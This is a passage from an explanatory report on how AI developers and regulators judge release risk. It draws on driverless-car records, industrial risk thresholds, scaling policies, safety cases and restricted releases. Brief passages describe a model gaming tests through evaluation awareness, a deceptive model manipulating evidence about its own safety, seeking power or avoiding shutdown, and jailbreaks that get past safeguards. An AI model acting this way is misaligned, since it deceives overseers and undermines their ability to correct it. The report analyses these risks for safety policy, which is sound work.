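| Size of the next stage, compared with the clean record | Needed to be 95% sure of no accident | Needed to be 99% sure of no accident |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times as large | 95% | 99% |
| 10 times | 93% | 99% |
| Equal | 82% | 96% |
| One fifth | 50% | 86% |
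| One twenty-fifth | 7% | 53% |

A developer that wants to be 95% sure about a stage 100 times as large as the trial has to be about 95% sure before the trial starts, so the trial adds almost nothing. It adds a great deal for small steps, and if the next stage is one twenty-fifth the size of the trial, the trial can nearly replace the prior belief. Bishop and colleagues see their method as a way to choose how fast to expand for a given level of risk, and they say it can't create evidence from nothing.

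A trouble-free record also covers less future time when use is growing. Suppose a company can be confident about five times as much operation as it has already completed. If the number of vehicles stays the same, one clean year covers the next five. If a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, one clean year covers only about the next year and a half, because more of them are on the road. Use of AI products can grow much faster than car fleets. If a model's total use doubled every three months, a clean record of any length would cover less than the next eight months.

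Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless vehicle safety, rejects this way of building trust. In his talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), he argued that it exposes other road users to undue risk, even when it starts from a belief that the system is probably perfect. He said phased releases of software updates have the same problem. He would rather base each expansion on the safety case, the argument for why the vehicle is safe, than on a record of trouble-free driving.

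His objection is partly that if the initial belief is wrong, the risk falls on whoever happens to be near the first vehicles. Bishop and colleagues could reply that their method at least lets decision-makers calculate how much risk they are imposing. But that calculation is only as good as the assessor's initial 90%, and it is hard to see where such a number would come from for a large language model, since nobody thinks these models are free of faults. The method can also start from a belief that failures are very rare, but even a very rare failure will eventually happen as use grows.

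### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Even when a model passes a test, the test can contain information about how likely the model was to fail. A model that refuses a dangerous request in a test might refuse it 999,999 times in a million, or only 60 times in 100. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to predict failures that haven't yet happened.

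"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" measures each test query's "elicitation probability", the chance that the model responds to it with a given harmful behaviour. On a suitable logarithmic scale, the highest probabilities tend to rise in a straight line as the number of queries grows. The paper fits this line to the ten highest probabilities among 1,000 test queries, then extends it to estimate the highest probability among 100,000.

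The researchers tried this on Claude models with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Over a wider range of tests, 72% were that close. The method underestimated the true figure 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from the average query. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they make developers overconfident.

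The work also shows how a model can be unsafe even if no single query is especially risky, because small chances of harm add up over many queries, as they do over the steps of a long task. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, at least one probably will, though no test of a single query would show cause for concern.

This improves on the rule of three and suits staged release. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers track the highest elicitation probability during use and forecast how much longer they can continue at low risk. A developer could then stop before the first failure, which counting failures doesn't allow. But with forecasts accurate only to within a factor of ten, a developer could confuse a 2% risk with a 20% one. The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the tests, whereas companies' models handle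 billions of queries a day.

The method also depends on failures having warning signs. Many harmful answers do, since the queries that produce them resemble queries that nearly did. But a fault that appears only in response to one particular trigger might leave no trace among ordinary queries, and the line would then not predict it. Jones and colleagues also tested whether models would choose to seek power or avoid being shut down. Their forecasts were fairly accurate, but they used multiple-choice questions, and a model may act differently in open-ended tasks.

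### What driverless cars have shown

Driverless cars are the best real example of these limits because companies count the miles and regulators count the crashes. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to prove that they are no more deadly than human drivers. Americans were dying at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the cars would need

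3 ÷ (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, they would need about 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies can't prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million clean miles would be enough for those.

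Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States, has driven almost that far, but only by putting its cars into service first. Its safety data cover about 271 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, which would be slightly short of Kalra and Paddock's minimum even if nobody had died in a crash with one of its cars.

The evidence is strong for less severe crashes. Waymo reports 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. That implies about 185 such crashes instead of more than 1,000, a gap far too big to be luck. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles that found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for people. Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries, but that figure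 rests on about three crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. Three more would double Waymo's rate, though it would still be far below the human one.

These results support the graded view. Waymo expanded step by step, and its cars now appear much safer than human drivers in the places it measured. Its success also depended on being able to learn from a crash and carry on.

California law requires companies to test autonomous vehicles in stages. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) reports that companies must test first with a safety driver and then without one, covering 50,000 miles in each phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. Even 50,000 miles without a crash would be consistent with a true rate of up to 6,000 crashes per 100 million miles, about 30 times the rate of reported crashes among human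 drivers. The mileage can reveal major faults, but the state needs other evidence to conclude that a car is safe.

In November 2026, California withdrew part of the permission it had given Waymo. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered the company off the freeways on November 11, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety".

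The department changed Waymo's permit instead of revoking it, so the cars could keep running on city streets. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the California halt was the state's second in 2026. Waymo had paused some freeway rides there in May to improve how its cars handle construction zones. ABC News reports that the November incident happened despite those corrections, so a fix had again needed its own evidence.

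The department acted on near misses before anyone was hurt or any cars collided. Near misses are far more common than deaths, so they are much quicker to learn from. They help only if they resemble the accidents people want to prevent, as a car driving among road workers clearly does.

The ban also doesn't contradict Waymo's good record, because the two concern different roads. Waymo's earlier published comparison used human crash rates on surface streets, and Quartz (2026) reports that analysts had pointed out that its cars drove only on urban roads the company had mapped in advance. Millions of trouble-free miles in cities are therefore weak evidence of how the cars will handle a closed freeway lane.

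### Why AI models are harder to judge

All these calculations assume that later use resembles earlier use. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) deals with cases where it may not, such as using a driverless car's winter record to judge its safety in summer. The assessor has to say how confident they are that the new conditions are no more dangerous, and the old record counts for less if that confidence is low. For a car, the assessor can compare the traffic and weather in the two seasons. Such a comparison is much harder for a general-purpose model, because wider access brings in people who use the model for new purposes and connect it to new tools.

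The system also changes from one version to the next. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes research on carrying evidence over between versions of a vehicle's software. Some of this research assumes that the new version is an improvement. That assumption can fail badly for AI: SecureBio found that an early GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused requests that its predecessor had refused. Without the assumption, each new model starts again with n close to zero.

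Copies of a model also share its faults, so their failures aren't independent. When three Waymo cars drove into the same construction closure, they were in effect making one mistake three times. A million copies of an AI agent could all make the same mistake if they met the same unusual situation on the same day. And if most of a model's clean record consists of very similar tasks, the record contains far fewer independent trials than tasks.

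The rule of three also assumes that nobody is searching for failures. Road users seldom try to make a driverless car crash, but plenty of people try to break the safeguards on AI models. If one prompt in ten million got past a model's safeguards, ordinary users sending ten million prompts a day would stumble on one about once a day. Once an attacker had found and published such a prompt, the number of failures would depend on how many people wanted the harmful answer.

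Developers can hire people to search for failures first, but they can't derive a failure rate from a search that finds nothing. Jones and colleagues note that such searches can miss a weakness by looking in the wrong place, and can also find failures too rare to matter in practice. The best evidence from a search is usually how long it took skilled attackers to succeed.

Finally, the calculations assume that a system behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. A model with evaluation awareness may behave differently, so only the tests it mistakes for real work would count towards n. Trouble-free use avoids this problem because the work is real. But, as with Bob the mock dictator, good behaviour without real power is weak evidence of how a model would behave with it. A billion trouble-free tasks would not test what a misaligned model does when it has a chance to seize power.

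## How is a graded risk turned into a decision to release?

Tests and trouble-free use give a developer a range of possible risk levels, but the developer still has to release the model or hold it back. Somebody has to set a limit on acceptable risk and decide what to do if the evidence can't show whether a model is within it. Nuclear, chemical and aviation engineers have dealt with both problems for decades.

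### How older industries draw the line

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, sorts risks into three bands according to the chance that an activity will kill a particular person in a given year.

| Band | Yearly chance of death for one person | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Reduce the risk or stop, except in extraordinary circumstances |
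| Tolerable | Between those limits and about 1 in a million | Reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below about 1 in a million | Keep it there |

The scheme has two lines instead of one, and in the middle band between them operators have to keep making the plant safer until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth. Suppose a new valve would prevent 0.1 deaths on average over the life of a plant, and the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million. The valve is worth £200,000. If it costs £250,000, the operator probably has to buy it, because the cost is only slightly more than the benefit. If it costs £5 million, the operator can refuse.

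This is hard to apply to a catastrophe that could kill everyone. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that the severity of such a harm seems to be infinite. Infinity multiplied by any chance above zero is still infinity, so a one-in-a-billion chance would count as the same risk as a one-in-two chance, and a safeguard that made the catastrophe less likely would not reduce the calculated risk. They suggest that the British duty eases the problem because it focuses on what more the developer could reasonably do.

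That helps in choosing safeguards, but somebody still has to set the upper limit, and HSE's limits for individuals give strange results here. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of human extinction would just meet the limit for a member of the public, yet with about 8 billion people alive, it would amount to 800,000 deaths a year on average. HSE has a separate limit for large accidents, under which the chance of one that kills 50 or more people shouldn't exceed 1 in 5,000 per year. If that limit fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for killing 8 billion people would be 1 in 800 billion per year. HSE never meant its figure for this purpose, and by the rule of three, no developer could run enough tests to show that it had met that limit.

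Engineers also need to know how reliable each safeguard has to be. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four levels of required reliability, called safety integrity levels.

| Level | Chance that the safeguard fails when needed | Chance of a dangerous failure per hour, if it works continuously |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
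| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

The risk determines the required level. If a boiler overheats dangerously once in ten years, and its owner can accept an explosion once in 50,000 years, the automatic cut-off may fail only once in every 5,000 times it is needed, which puts it at level 3. An AI filter that missed one dangerous request in ten would fall just short of level 1.

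### Thresholds based on what a model can do

AI developers mostly define their risk thresholds by a model's abilities. Abilities are only part of the risk, because a model that could help somebody build a weapon does no harm unless someone wants to build one and gets past the safeguards. But developers can test for abilities before release, whereas they can only guess how many people will attempt an attack.

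Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has four thresholds.

| Threshold | What triggers it | What Anthropic plans to do | What it thinks every leading developer should show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | The AI significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Keep its filters, access checks, attack tests and security at least as strong as now | Individuals and small teams don't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
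| New kinds of chemical or biological weapon | The AI can stand in for one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise governments on specific threats | Even well-funded groups don't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | People rely on the AI so heavily, and give it so much access, that it could plausibly commit disastrous sabotage | Publish what it knows about its models' abilities and behaviour, its monitoring, and the level of risk | The AI won't carry out such sabotage |
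| Automated research | AI could replace the company's whole research staff at competitive cost, or is probably doubling the pace of AI progress | Attempt unprecedented security, log all critical development work, assess alignment, and publish reviewed risk reports | No user, thief or employee gets significant help with a catastrophe, and the AI is unlikely to cause one itself |

Anthropic expects to carry out its own plans whatever its competitors do, but it won't commit unilaterally to meeting the standards in the last column. Until February 2026 it had a stricter policy of not training or deploying a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. Anthropic now argues that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could be less safe. It still promises to delay development in some cases, for example if it has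 a clear lead, its model is past the automated-research threshold, and it can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave promises in place that it won't follow. But in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, its researchers also worry that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Any company in a race could use Anthropic's argument equally well, and if they all adopted it, the least careful company would still determine how fast the others moved.

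The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. A model is "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open up entirely new ones. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. A Critical rating does not rule out release. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and released it with safeguards.

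Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each of its "critical capability levels" to give itself time to prepare. Under the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, it reviews a safety case before publicly releasing a model that has reached one of these levels. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) describes an early use of the alerts. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, that a revision might reach the full level within months, and that it had sped up its work on safeguards. Newman and colleagues approve of the warning but find it "chilling" that Google alone chose the threshold, decided whether the model had crossed it and decided what to do next.

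They recommend thresholds with a margin of safety, like the one the alert provides. But a developer can choose a sensible margin only if it can predict how fast abilities will grow. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold margin of scaling between the models the company tested and dangerous ones. The company dropped the number in 2024 because it couldn't confidently predict, with its methods, how far away a threshold was.

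### Anthropic's borderline case

A model close to a threshold is the hardest to judge. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and needed more subjective judgements than the company would like. So it published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised to do for every leading model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. This is a sensible way to handle a borderline case when the extra precaution takes little effort, but it is much harder for a company to do the same when the precaution is to give up a release.

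By November the question was whether AI was doubling the pace of AI progress, which Anthropic defines as making two years' normal progress in one. If models normally improve as much in a year as they would from nine times the computing power, a doubled pace is equivalent to 81 times the computing power (9 × 9) in a year. Doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the pace of progress. Anthropic has had to clarify the threshold twice since February and says it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

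The company's assessment changed quickly, as Zinner (2026) recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Its August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. In early November it told investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On November 9 it published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a model it judged, with some uncertainty, not to have met the threshold. A day later it told investors that it had met the threshold, because of "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not because of what it had observed in current models. The last two statements are compatible because the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research.

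METR had just finished its own investigation, described in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. They estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

It is uncertain whether the true figure is above two, which is the point that matters. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central figure as 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If that interval is treated loosely as a range of probabilities, the chance that the true figure is above two is roughly 40%. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates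 from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

A rule with a threshold has to treat 1.9 and 2.1 differently, even though no reasonable safety decision should depend on which is the true figure. It therefore matters what happens on each side of the threshold. In this case, meeting it called for more logging, security work and outside review, but didn't oblige Anthropic to stop releasing models. When the consequences are this mild, acting slightly too early does little harm.

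The company also has a good reason to act on expectations. Benchmarks measure finished models, so they show a change in the pace of research only after a delay. If the pace doubles and the company needs six months of results to confirm it, by then it will have made as much progress as it used to make in a year, and its safeguards would have to catch up with models that already existed.

However, outsiders can't easily check a forecast. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. It also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including forecasts for future models, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. This matters less when a company uses a forecast to impose stricter rules on itself, but it would matter a great deal if a company used an unpublished forecast to argue that it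 was still far from a threshold.

Crossing a threshold doesn't show that a model is dangerous. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by then. METR treats the threshold as an early warning. The right response to that warning depends on the rest of the case for safety.

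### What goes into a safety case

When a model reaches a capability threshold, its developer needs a stronger argument that it is safe, and a safety case is that argument written down. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and they later spread to fields such as car-making and healthcare. A safety case has a claim, an argument for it, evidence supporting the argument, and the assumptions the argument depends on.

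Suppose a developer has a model that is very good at finding security flaws, and wants to give it to 40 water and power companies for 90 days. The developer might claim that this release has less than a 1% chance of contributing to a serious cyberattack. This claim specifies the users, the period and the harm, whereas "the model is safe" would be too vague to test.

The argument could be that the release can cause an attack in only three ways, and that their probabilities add up to less than 1%. An outsider could steal an account, an approved employee could misuse one, or the model could attack something unprompted.

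| Part of the argument | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Few outsiders get in, and monitoring catches most who do | Security inspections, and the share of staged break-ins that the monitor caught | Real intruders behave like the testers who staged the break-ins |
| Employees can't misuse the model for long | Identity checks, and the time it took to catch staged misuse | The companies report staff who leave |
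| The model rarely attacks anything unprompted, and monitoring would catch it | Realistic trials with the filters on and off | The model behaves in trials as it does in real use |
| The developer can stop an attack in progress | Timed shutdown drills | The attack is slow enough for a shutdown to help |

Putting numbers on the first row shows why the size of the release has to be part of the claim. Suppose each company has a 1% chance of losing an account to an intruder during the 90 days. The monitor misses one intruder in ten, and one in ten of those it misses goes on to cause a serious attack. The chance for each company is then

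0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

For 40 companies, the chance of at least one attack is 1 − 0.9999^40, or about 0.4%. That leaves 0.6% for the other two routes. For 4,000 companies, it is 1 − 0.9999^4000, or about 33%. The claim is now false, even though the model, its safeguards and the test results are the same. The developer would have to make an attack about 100 times less likely at each company before widening access that far.

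All these numbers are invented, and a real developer would struggle to defend some of them, especially the share of missed intruders who cause an attack. Writing them down is still useful because a reviewer can then challenge each one separately. The developer also learns what to measure during the limited release. If intruders took over two accounts in the first month, the developer would know that its 1% was probably too low, well before deciding on the wider release.

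The argument that connects evidence to claim is easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template in which the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel cyberattack" rests directly on evidence. A poor score on hacking tests shows only that the model failed those tests, so the missing argument would have to explain why attackers with more time, better tools and cleverer prompts would fail too.

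### How the argument changes as models improve

Safety cases for AI usually rely on one of three arguments, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025): that the model can't cause the harm (inability), that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model could cause it (control), or that the model is unlikely to attempt it (alignment).

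Inability is the easiest of these to establish. If a model can't plan a simple laboratory procedure even with expert help, nobody needs to know its goals or whether its filters work. The main difficulty is making sure that the tests bring out the model's full ability. Anthropic found in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping its best answer. An inability argument also fails once a model gains the ability. For hacking, it had failed by the time GPT-6.2 Astra solved the UK's hardest simulated network in every run.

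The developer then has to rely on control. The best evidence that control works comes from tests in which people try to defeat the safeguards, or in which researchers instruct a model to misbehave while others try to catch it. A safety argument based on control can hold even if the model is misaligned, but only if the safeguards are at least as capable as what they guard against. The argument weakens as models get better at hiding their reasoning and recognising tests.

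Beyond that point, the developer has to argue that the model can be trusted. No test comes close to settling this, because a trustworthy model and a patient, deceptive one would both behave well during testing. The developer would need evidence from the model's training and from tools that examine its internal workings, as well as from its behaviour.

Anthropic's policy anticipates this change. For misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, it expects the first safety arguments to be fairly simple and to depend heavily on what models can't do. Later ones should combine restrictions, monitoring and evidence about the model's tendencies. Anthropic adds that, at the automated-research threshold, AI systems might be doing much of the analysis behind the risk assessment. A deceptive system could then manipulate the evidence about its own safety, so the developer would already need some trust in the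 system to rely on that evidence.

Current safety cases still depend mostly on what models cannot do. In October 2026 METR reviewed what Anthropic's August risk report had concluded about misalignment in high-stakes settings. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but its main reason was that the models' abilities were limited, not that their safeguards or alignment training were good enough. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

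This is reassuring about the models METR reviewed but worrying for their successors. Risk that is low because a model has weak abilities won't stay low in a more capable model, though risk that is low because of strong safeguards might. Developers who keep releasing stronger models because the last one was safe may be relying on a limitation that the next model no longer has.

### Safety engineers' objections

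Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" without most of the method behind it. In older industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and update it until they retire the system. Most AI safety cases start when the model is finished and justify its release on the grounds that the developer looked for problems and found no serious ones.

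A jet engine is safe because engineers made hundreds of decisions to reduce the chance of failure. Tests such as firing birds into the engine confirm those decisions, but nobody considers an engine safe only because it survived the tests. For an AI model, the equivalent decisions include which data to leave out of training so that the model never learns to make certain weapons, and whether to adopt a design that performs better but leaves less of its reasoning visible.

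A safety case can also become what engineers call "paper safety", a document written to justify a decision already made. Ryan Greenblatt similarly worries that asking developers to argue for safety will distort their thinking, and he thinks they should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence, including evidence of danger, throughout development. They are right, but a company that will earn billions from a release has a strong incentive not to do this properly. METR found a milder version of this problem in Anthropic's February risk report, which relied partly on a survey of how staff used the company's models. METR thought the survey provided little information about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the way its questions were framed.

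The engineers' criticism is strongest on timing, since a developer that waits until a model is finished has lost its best chance to change it. The engineers are less able to explain how to measure the remaining risk. Feakins and colleagues expect many of their field's quantitative methods to work poorly on systems as unpredictable as large AI models. They also acknowledge that AI developers, unlike car-makers, have no industry standards from which to derive specific safety requirements. Better engineering habits would make an AI safety case more honest and more complete, but they wouldn't yet produce a figure to compare with HSE's limits.

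Such a case is supposed to satisfy the rules in a company's safety framework. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 AI developers on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice among the 12 on each criterion would still have scored only 54%.

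All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most scored close to zero on committing to look for unknown dangers, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. Most also reserved the right to decide for themselves about major steps such as pausing development.

The scores measure what companies promised in writing, which may be better or worse than what they do. They also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, and Stelling and colleagues think low scores may be natural in such a young field. Still, the results on risk tolerance are a serious problem if these frameworks are meant to decide releases. Without a stated limit, a company can conclude after almost any test that the remaining risk is acceptable, and nobody can show that it has broken its own rules. California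 can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which may even encourage companies to keep their commitments vague.

### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is weak, the decision often depends on who has to prove their case. Suppose everyone agrees that a release should go ahead only if the chance of catastrophe is below 1%, but the best evidence shows that it is between 0.1% and 5%. The developer can't release the model if it has to prove the risk is below the limit, but the government can't stop the release if it has to prove the risk is above the limit.

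In aviation, the burden is on the manufacturer, which can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until a regulator has certified it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recommends the same approach for AI. He argues that governments should block or reverse the release of the most powerful models if they "do not meet high standards of safety". He adds that stricter measures may be needed if AI comes to look less like aircraft and more like nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon.

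Anthropic's detailed proposal would require less than his comparison suggests. Its June policy paper (Anthropic, 2026) proposes that large developers test their models for four catastrophic risks, publish the results and hire an independent evaluator to review them. The rules would cover companies that use more than 10^25 calculations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research. A government agency could act if a developer skipped these steps, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked access, or if either the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could seek fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use.

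The developer would therefore have to produce evidence, but it wouldn't have to prove that its model was safe. One optional safeguard against government overreach would also prevent the agency from acting on its own view of the risk. In the example above, an evaluator who reported only that the risk was between 0.1% and 5% might not have found a "significant" risk, and the release could go ahead. The outcome would depend heavily on who chose the evaluator. Anthropic recognises that companies might shop around for a lenient evaluator, and suggests that agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Newman and colleagues want independent bodies to help set the thresholds as well.

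In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which would put more of the burden of proof on the government. According to The Next Web, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It is much harder to prove that a catastrophe is imminent than that the risk is too high. If a court required the government to show that a catastrophe was more likely than not, a model with a 20% chance of causing one could stay on the market.

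In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would instead outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. A strong safety case wouldn't exempt a system from the ban.

| Proposal | Who has to show what | If the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's comparison with aircraft | The developer, that its model meets high safety standards | No release |
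| Anthropic's policy paper | The developer, that it has done the tests and reviews; the agency, that there has been a violation | Release, unless an assessment finds a significant risk |
| The leaked bill | The government, that there is an imminent catastrophic risk | Release |
| The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | For systems under the ban, no proof of safety is enough | Depends on whether the ban covers the system |

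These proposals roughly follow the disagreement about whether safety comes in degrees. A ban makes most sense to people who think no evidence available before the first critical try could be good enough. A rule that lets releases continue until someone proves danger makes most sense if failures are small and developers can correct them. That rule is open to Brundage's objection that developers would keep shipping until the evidence of danger was overwhelming.

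A ban would not end arguments about evidence, because somebody would have to decide whether a given system had the forbidden traits. That would be difficult for systems near the threshold, as it was for Anthropic and METR, and developers would have a strong incentive to make their systems appear to fall just below it.

Lawmakers could instead increase the burden at each step of a release, since a mistake with 40 approved companies is easier to reverse than one with the general public. Anthropic's policy paper does this to a small extent. Developers would have to publish a system card when they made a significantly more capable model generally available, but they could wait until the next six-monthly risk report to cover a model with only a few approved customers. In the invented example, the developer could go from 40 companies to 4,000 without publishing a new system card, even though the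 chance of an attack would rise from 0.4% to 33%.

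## What does restricting who gets a model achieve?

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each held back a leading model, or some of its abilities, mostly because they feared what hackers would do with it. Restricting access can give defenders time to fix weak points before attackers have the same tool. It can also give developers a chance to spot misuse early, the option to withdraw the model, and time to build safeguards for a wider release. Judging by the year's releases, restriction does provide time for defenders and for safeguards, but developers learn much less about misuse than they might hope. They can also withdraw a model, though this has serious drawbacks once many people use it.

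### A head start for defenders

On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to 11 large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to over 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A flaw in the operating system OpenBSD was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. Anthropic expected others, some of them possibly less careful, to build models this good before long.

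By June 2, the first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company was then adding about 150 organisations.

It is less clear how much of this was due to the model. A hacker needs to find a flaw and then write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 benchmarks, mostly of exploit writing, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend.

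Epoch AI found no equally good measure of how well models find flaws. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, so the organisations may just have searched harder. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked code library whose maintainers had already run other AI tools on it. Some security professionals thought the public reaction was overblown. Isaac Evans, who runs the security company Semgrep, called the model "a real technical advance" but told Insurance Journal (*Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated*, 2026) that nobody knew enough about its effects in the field to justify the response.

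The partners might have found many of the same flaws with a weaker model and the same budget. The restriction mattered more for keeping the model from attackers, because its clearest improvement was in writing exploits. Defenders benefit from that skill too, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and saves them from checking false alarms.

The head start was fairly short. AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called Mythos Preview a step up in a field already improving rapidly. By mid-May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported outside tests in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber looked just as powerful. Epoch AI thinks early comparisons with GPT-5.5 were misleading, because some used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview and others used tests too easy to separate the two.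 But on June 26, 80 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI reported that its new GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with it at writing exploits.

Whether 80 days is long enough depends on how fast software makers and their customers fix flaws. If they fix half of the remaining flaws every six weeks, a quarter are left after 12 weeks and about 3% after 30 weeks. An attacker often needs only one flaw to get in, so fixing three-quarters of them may prevent far fewer than three-quarters of the attacks.

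### Filters, and a recall after three days

Anthropic also used the time to work on safeguards. It planned to try new ones first on a less dangerous Claude Opus model. In the month before its next big launch, it doubled the number of people working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams. On June 9, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, it released the filtered Claude Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of Glasswing partners.

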